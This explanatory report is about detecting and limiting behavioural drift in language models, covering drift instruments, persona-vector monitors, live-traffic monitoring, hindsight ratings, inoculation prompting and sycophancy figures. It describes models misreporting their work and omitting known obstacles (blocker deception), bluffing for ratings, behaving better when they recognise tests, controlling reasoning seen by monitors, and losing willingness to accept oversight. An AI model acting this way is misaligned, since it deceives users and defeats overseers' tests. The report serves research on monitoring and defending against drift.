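Kaplan's instrument measures drift in a model's dispositions, meaning its stable behavioural tendencies. One set of 30 questions tests whether a model declines resources or powers beyond what its task needs. Another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions has six paraphrases. A third set contains 35 harmful requests that the model should refuse. A separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, sorts the answers into categories, one of which counts as "aligned".

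To test how much drift the instrument could detect, Kaplan deliberately caused drift by fine-tuning two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 6,000 medical questions with answers. He varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful from none to all, and called this share the dose. He compared each fine-tuned model with a copy trained only on correct answers, because a comparison with the original model would have mixed the effect of harmful advice with that of fine-tuning. Even training on correct advice weakened refusals, and it lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

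*Before measuring drift, Kaplan checked that the instrument showed no drift when nothing had changed.* Each of 40 model set-ups answered the questions about self-interest twice. The two sets of scores typically differed by about three points, and the difference was statistically significant in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. The judge accounted for only 2–16% of the variability in comparisons and the models' own randomness for most of the rest, so adding questions would improve precision more than finding a better judge.

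The smallest drift the instrument had an 80% chance of detecting was 2.8 times the standard error, the typical random error in a comparison. For self-interest, this was about 3 points for Qwen when it reasoned before answering, and 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen without reasoning. For harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points, so a result of "no drift" there could miss a large change. Halving the smallest detectable drift would take four times as many questions.

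An overall score can hide large changes in individual dispositions. In a trial run covering seven dispositions, Qwen trained entirely on harmful advice scored only 2.6 points lower overall than the reference, within the margin of error. But its self-interest score had fallen by about 18 points and its acceptance of oversight by about 16, although the second result was borderline. If all seven dispositions counted equally, those two falls would lower the overall score by about five points, and small gains elsewhere could offset part of that. Results chosen for their size tend to shrink when repeated, so Kaplan wrote new questions for both dispositions before the main experiments. The fall in self-interest scores shrank to 12 points but remained clear.

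### Reasoning can hide drift

Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Kaplan tested the same trained models with this feature on and off. The table shows the change in the share of aligned answers about self-interest, in percentage points relative to the reference.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama, no reasoning feature |
|---|---|---|---|
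| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen showed no detectable drift until 90% of its training answers were harmful, whereas drift was clear at 50% with reasoning off. When 75% of the training answers were harmful, Qwen also gave harmful advice on far fewer new medical questions with reasoning on (2%) than with it off (42%).

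A little reasoning hid most of the drift at the 75% dose. In a separate experiment, Qwen's self-interest scores fell by 21 points with no reasoning and by 5 points when it could reason for up to 256 tokens, though it often didn't finish within that limit. When repeated dots or a repeated sentence replaced the reasoning, scores fell by about 15 points, so having any text before the answer may have had some effect, though Kaplan considers this less certain.

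Misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer occurred in fewer than 2% of cases, so Qwen didn't seem to be reasoning its way to a bad answer and then concealing it. Kaplan offers three other explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also let earlier safety training correct the answer. Finally, reasoning made even the reference model more aligned, which left less room for differences to show, although this can't account for a gap of about 30 points.

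These results show that measured drift can depend on whether the model uses reasoning. A developer who tests a model with reasoning but deploys it without reasoning to save time or money could release a model with drift that the test could not have detected. Kaplan recommends testing with and without reasoning.

It is uncertain how far the findings extend, because both models were small and Kaplan caused the drift by fine-tuning them on harmful advice. The study did not test ordinary product updates, and most doses were tested with only one training run. The questions also looked like tests, with an average rating of 6 out of 7 for test-likeness. The most test-like questions about self-interest showed no less drift than the others, but a model that deliberately behaved better during tests could still escape detection.

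### Counting in live traffic

Live traffic consists of real requests and is far larger than any test set. A tester needs about 235,000 responses per version to distinguish a habit that appears in one answer per 10,000 from one that appears in two. That is a very large test set but a small sample of ChatGPT's traffic. OpenAI found the model's habit of mentioning goblins by counting words in that traffic.

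Rates measured in real conversations can change because users' requests change. Suppose a model mentions goblins in 2% of conversations about fantasy and 0.1% of all others. If fantasy grows from 5% to 10% of conversations, the overall rate rises from 0.195% to 0.29%, an increase of about half, although the model hasn't changed. Comparing conversations on the same subject reduces this error. An A/B test removes most of it, but only while the old version is still running.

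Traits without a distinctive vocabulary have to be scored by a judge, and judging every conversation is expensive. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) used stored answers with human ratings to simulate a cheaper system, in which a cheap judge scored every answer and a stronger judge scored a sample. When quality fell slightly in a single topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop, but one that tracked each topic separately did. The pooled score failed for much the same reason as the overall score in Kaplan's trial run.

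Continuous monitoring also raises the chance of a false alarm. Li tested a common method that repeats a significance test after every new observation, and it raised an alarm in 75% of simulated streams with no change. Li's alternative works like a gambler who starts with one unit and repeatedly bets that something has changed. Reaching 100 units raises an alarm. If nothing has changed, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1%, no matter how often the tester looks. With ten such tests running together, two for each of five qualities, the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%. In the simulation, it was about 3%.

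Li placed these bets on the judge's scores for a fixed set of human-rated answers, called anchors. The deployed model can't affect the anchors, so a change in their scores must come from the judge. With 200 anchors and frequent checks, the system detected a real change of judge in all 60 runs on one data set and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and a quarter as many checks, it detected the change in only four of 60 runs on each. When Li made the judge artificially harsher, the system with the smaller set of anchors wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on the first data set.

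### Reading traits inside the model

The methods so far measure what a model writes. In 2025 Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which measure traits in a model's internal activity. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a developer can compute one from a plain description of a trait. The developer collects the model's internal activity for responses that show the trait and for responses that don't, then subtracts one average from the other:

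persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it.

If a later version's activity has moved along the persona vector for a trait, that version may have gained some of the trait. Persona vectors can also help predict how fine-tuning will change a model, so they are useful for screening data before training.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, extended the idea to seven traits at once. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, causes harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects. The researchers calculated a direction for each trait from the model before fine-tuning and kept those directions fixed. At each checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the model's average activity had moved along each direction:

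movement = (activity now − activity at the start) · trait direction.

The dot product multiplies the matching components and adds the results, so only movement along the trait's direction counts. A statistical model used the seven results to predict how often the checkpoint would give misaligned answers. The team called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned. Across 468 checkpoints trained on data sets the monitor had never seen, it missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. It flagged the danger at least as early as the behavioural test in 20 of 24 dangerous training runs.

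Using several traits mattered because harmless training can also cause large internal changes. Two Llama models moved about equally far along the main direction of change, yet one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. The full set of seven measurements distinguished the two models. Both had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers warn that the monitor may need recalibration for other models or training methods.

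Kaplan used the same measurements on his own models. At the 75% dose, Qwen's reading for power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its level at the 100% dose, though its answers after reasoning had barely changed. But training on correct advice had already moved this reading about twice as far as the harmful advice then did, without making the model's answers about self-interest worse, so Kaplan compared each reading with that of a model trained on harmless data. Readings from two training runs that differed only in their random starting point also differed by up to about 20% of the full shift, so a small movement may be due to chance.

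Outsiders usually can't use this method, because it requires access to the model's internal activity. The directions are also specific to the model they were calculated from. If a later version has a new base model, as GPT-5.5 reportedly does, the old directions may no longer correspond to the same traits, though testers can still ask both versions the same questions.

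## What can developers do to limit drift?

Once a developer has measured drift, the remedy depends on which part of the feedback loop reinforced the unwanted behaviour. If users give flattering answers higher ratings, the developer can change how it collects ratings. If training on reused answers passes the behaviour to a new model, the developer has to clean the training data. Checks before release can catch some of the problems that these two remedies miss.

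### Ratings that wait for the outcome

Someone who rates an answer immediately is partly rating a guess about how a purchase or decision will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that guess. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) remove this influence by showing raters a simulated outcome before they rate the answer.

Suppose a customer wants an 8K television, and the only one in the shop has a 30% chance of being 8K. A suitable purchase is worth 1 point, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. If the shop's chatbot admits that it doesn't know the resolution, the customer buys nothing and scores 0. If it bluffs that the television is 90% likely to be 8K and the customer believes it, the customer expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points, but the true expected score is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Bluffing therefore earns higher ratings than honesty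 if customers rate the chatbot immediately, but lower ratings if they wait until they know whether the television is 8K.

In RLHS, a language model acting as a "world model" simulates the outcome without seeing the conversation, so the chatbot can't influence the simulation by sounding more confident. The world model can still be wrong. If it estimated a 60% chance of 8K, the bluff would earn 0.2 points on average and beat the honest answer.

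Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about courses. The chatbot saw a table of three options with eight features each, while the simulated customer had to ask about them. Llama-3.1-70B played both the customer and the world model. For each setting, the team trained small Llama models on 10,000 comparisons between conversations. They scored a suitable purchase by dividing the price of the cheapest suitable option by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8.

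In the shopping setting, training on immediate ratings raised customers' satisfaction while their true score fell below zero, which is worse than buying nothing. With hindsight ratings, the true score rose during training and ended above zero. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions met the customer's 8K requirement when neither did, while the hindsight-trained one said that none of the options had 8K. Liang and colleagues also report that hindsight training on shopping alone improved results on general tests of hallucination, sycophancy and privacy. In an online study, they also report, real people made better choices and were more satisfied with the hindsight-trained chatbot.

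Shopping suits the method because the outcome is clear and arrives quickly. It would be much harder to simulate whether a piece of advice will damage a friendship over the following year. The method also assumes that the user's preferences don't change. In hindsight, a shopper can recognise a false belief about a television, but someone whom a chatbot has converted to a conspiracy theory may still be glad of it afterwards.

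A developer could instead wait for real outcomes. After the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI said it would change its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Waiting avoids simulation errors, but some users will never return to give a rating. The other ratings will be for an older version of the model, a problem Cursor's short cycle is meant to avoid.

### Asking for the fault during training

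Earlier sections described several ways to limit drift during training, including restarting from the original model, penalising movement away from it, pooling feedback and adding safety data. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) proposes a less obvious method, in which the developer uses the training prompts to tell the model to show the unwanted trait, then removes that instruction before deployment.

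The loss formula for SFT suggests why this could work. If the model gives a flattering opening phrase a probability of 1%, the loss on that phrase in a training example is −log 0.01 = 4.6, and training pushes hard to make the phrase more likely. If an instruction to flatter has already raised the probability to 80%, the loss is only 0.22, so the example puts little pressure on the model to change how it behaves without the instruction.

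One general instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", almost completely prevented three narrow data sets from causing emergent misalignment, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data. The method also protected against backdoors (behaviours set off by a hidden trigger) and subliminal transfer. It needs no extra data or access to the model's internal activity, so it is easy to try. *Inoculation Prompting* leaves a full explanation of the mechanism to future work.

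Inoculation may come too late if an earlier version of the model has already acquired the trait. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a specific prompt no longer kept the goblin habit from spreading once the model had learned the habit without that prompt. The instruction may also have to match the trait closely, since the goblins spread beyond OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, which asked for playful language. However, that happened during RL, where the model writes its own answers, so the loss argument above doesn't directly apply.

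The developer also has to anticipate the fault, at least in general terms. Removing the instruction doesn't necessarily remove the model's ability to behave badly, so a user who writes a similar prompt might bring the trait back. And if the developer later reuses the training answers without the instruction, the next model could learn the fault from them.

### Tracing and filtering reused answers

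A provenance record can prevent that last mistake. For each training example, it lists the model version that produced it, the system prompt used, the reward that scored it and the rule that selected it. A developer who discovers a fault can then find every later data set that contains answers from the same source. OpenAI traced the goblins by searching for words, but a search for answers scored by the Nerdy reward would also find playful answers that mention no creatures.

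A provenance rule also discards sound data. If the Nerdy reward had scored 2,000 stored answers and 100 of them mentioned a creature, a word filter would remove those 100, while a provenance rule would remove all 2,000. Keeping complete records also takes effort at every step, and a single undocumented copy can make it impossible to trace where data came from.

Content filters are more selective. Usually another model judges each example, and its accuracy determines whether the filter can keep up with the loop. Suppose users' choices multiply the odds of a flattering example by k in each round, and a filter then removes a share c of the flattering examples and nothing else. The odds change by a factor of

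k × (1 − c),

so flattery grows if the filter catches less than 1 − 1/k of it. If users are twice as likely to pick a flattering answer, as in the earlier example of curated outputs, the filter has to catch more than half. Starting from 10%, the flattering share rises to 41% after ten rounds if the filter catches 40% of the flattery, but falls to 1.2% if it catches 60%.

This calculation assumes that the filter works equally well in every round. But each new model learns from the flattery that the filter missed, so the flattery may become subtler and harder to catch. Williams and colleagues' booking model similarly switched to a subtler tactic that the filter often missed.

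Some traits pass from teacher to student through training data in which a content filter can find no sign of them, as the experiments with number sequences and letter counting showed. Recording which model produced the data helps more, because this hidden transfer depends largely on the teacher and student sharing a base model. A developer who knows that a teacher has an unwanted trait can exclude all of its answers, or use them only to train a student with a different base. Neither method helps if nobody has noticed the trait.

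A developer's records also don't track model-written text outside the company. Users publish it, and other developers train on it without knowing which version wrote it. According to thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI has strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation. These protections may make it harder to copy a model's outputs in bulk, but they can't label text that is already on the internet.

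### Checks before release

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update that it had launched despite testers' doubts. On 2 May, it committed to treating hallucination, deception, poor reliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence came from indirect measurements or expert impressions and A/B tests looked good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and would give hands-on testing more weight. In some cases, users could opt in to an "alpha" phase and comment on a model before its release. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

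The sycophancy tests probably matter most, because in April the testers had only their impressions to weigh against favourable A/B results. Alpha testing is weaker protection against flattery because volunteers can explain what they dislike, but may enjoy flattery as much as the people in the A/B test apparently did.

Blocking rules also delay harmless releases. If a developer runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will go off in 64% of releases that have no fault. Reducing each test's chance to 0.25% lowers that share to about 5%, but the developer then needs nearly twice as many responses per test to detect the same change as often.

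By September 2026, OpenAI was also running alignment tests that could block its own staff from using a model, followed by a period of restricted access (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). The company introduced these controls because of GPT-6 Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks, not because of flattery. Before release, it also simulated the model's behaviour on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, a method that can reveal a change before any customer meets it. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the monitor judged the models' written reasoning, and Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there.

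OpenAI also uses some complaints as a test instead of a reward. It takes conversations in which users flagged a factual error by an earlier model, then checks whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. The score doesn't depend on users' approval, so a model can't raise it by pleasing them. But the test can include only errors that somebody noticed.

Developers can correct for a metric's known bias towards an irrelevant trait before comparing candidate models. HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, can give answers higher scores for being longer. OpenAI therefore subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. Before this correction, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 58.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.6. Afterwards, both scored 57.0, so Terra's entire lead came from writing longer answers. Developers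 could correct for flattery in the same way if they had a reliable measure of it and knew how much it raised the score.

### What companies report about sycophancy

AI companies publish the results of such tests in the system cards that accompany major releases. The figures available for 2025 suggest a large improvement. On an offline sycophancy test listed by the benchmark-tracking site wizwand (*Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*), GPT-4o scored 14.5, GPT-5's main model 5.2 (64% lower) and its reasoning model 4.0, where lower is better. In preliminary tests with real users, listed in wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

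Anthropic has reported reductions of similar size. Its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1 on the Petri evaluation set, according to the research note *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026). Anthropic also included sycophancy in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.5. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, it described sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but qualified this with a remark about "wet blanket" responses, a phrase that suggests the opposite fault of dampening users' enthusiasm.

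OpenAI's recent system cards give more space to behaviour related to sycophancy. In the GPT-6 Astra card of 3 September 2026, the sections on model safety, health, hallucinations and alignment have no heading for sycophancy, but they do cover emotional reliance, on which OpenAI reports that Astra improved. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) had introduced a benchmark for emotional reliance. In tests designed to provoke dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra and was ten times as likely not to disclose that its search tool was unavailable.

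Some of that progress may not have lasted. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) has a section on "blocker deception". In the passages thezvi quotes, OpenAI says the GPT-6.2 models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. Leaving out an obstacle resembles sycophancy if it gives users the news they hoped for. But tests for blocker deception can't replace a measure of sycophancy, since a model could describe its own work honestly and still praise every business plan.

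Independent tests are less favourable than the companies' figures. In April 2026, wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100* listed sycophancy rates of 68% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, 53% for both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and 34% for the much older GPT-4o. If each figure rests on 100 cases, the 19-point gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o is unlikely to be due to chance. The result comes from a later model and a different test, so it doesn't refute the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but it shows how much the choice of test can affect the ranking.

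In *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, Gubailovsky describes a Stanford study of how known weaknesses of language models had changed over the years. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but three had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with users.

### What outsiders can't verify

Readers need the starting rate to interpret a percentage reduction. If Claude Opus 4.1 was sycophantic in 10% of the test conversations, an 85% reduction would leave 1.5%, and if it was sycophantic in 40%, 6% would remain. Reductions reported in successive system cards can be combined only if the cards used the same test and the same judge. In that case, a 60% reduction followed by a 50% reduction amounts to a total reduction of 80%. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with its latest ones, because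 its data sets and graders change. It also notes that its comparison figures may come from later versions of the older models, so readers have no fixed baseline for measuring change.

Many of the tests use private conversations, so outsiders can't rerun them. OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the test. HealthBench is public, so another laboratory could in principle have found the error. A similar error in a private sycophancy test could go unnoticed for much longer. Outsiders also can't tell whether a behaviour test has ever blocked a launch unless the company says so.

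Even an outside evaluator with special access may not test the model that customers use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed an early version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, that version was stronger at AI research than the released model. A difference in tone would be easier to overlook than a difference in ability. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better. OpenAI reports more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, so a good test score is now weaker evidence of how the model behaves with real users.

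### The price of restraint

A restraint that prevents unwanted change can also prevent wanted change. One example is the penalty for moving away from a reference model, in the reward formula from the section on user ratings. Suppose users' ratings wrongly add 1 point to flattering answers, while an accurate reward subtracts 1 point from answers with outdated advice. The table shows the result of training with different penalty weights.

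| Penalty weight t | Flattering answers (10% at the start) | Outdated answers (60% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 58% |
| 1 | 23% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 1% |

The strongest penalty keeps flattery almost constant but corrects almost none of the outdated advice, while the weakest removes the outdated advice but makes nearly every answer flattering. No setting solves both problems. Measures that remove the bonus for flattery, as hindsight ratings might, let the developer use a weaker penalty and correct real faults faster.

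Training against a fixed reference also tends to preserve the reference's faults. Keeping GPT-4o close to the version that OpenAI restored, for example, would have tended to preserve that version's flattery. But if a developer replaces the reference after every round, small changes can compound. The developer can instead keep one reference for training, which it replaces only when a new model passes its tests, and another for measurement, which it never replaces.

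Release checks can also slow repairs. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt within hours of deciding the update had gone wrong, and a long approval process would have prolonged the flattery. Going back to an earlier version needs less testing than launching a new one, because the developer already knows how the earlier one behaves in use.

Pushing a sycophancy score down can also make a model too quick to disagree. If a test contains only users' mistakes, a model that contradicts everyone gets a perfect score. Anthropic's remark about "wet blanket" responses suggests that this risk is real. When measuring refusals, OpenAI already compares how safely a model handles harmful requests with how helpful it is on legitimate ones. A sycophancy test needs the same balance, with some cases where the user is wrong and others where the user is right.
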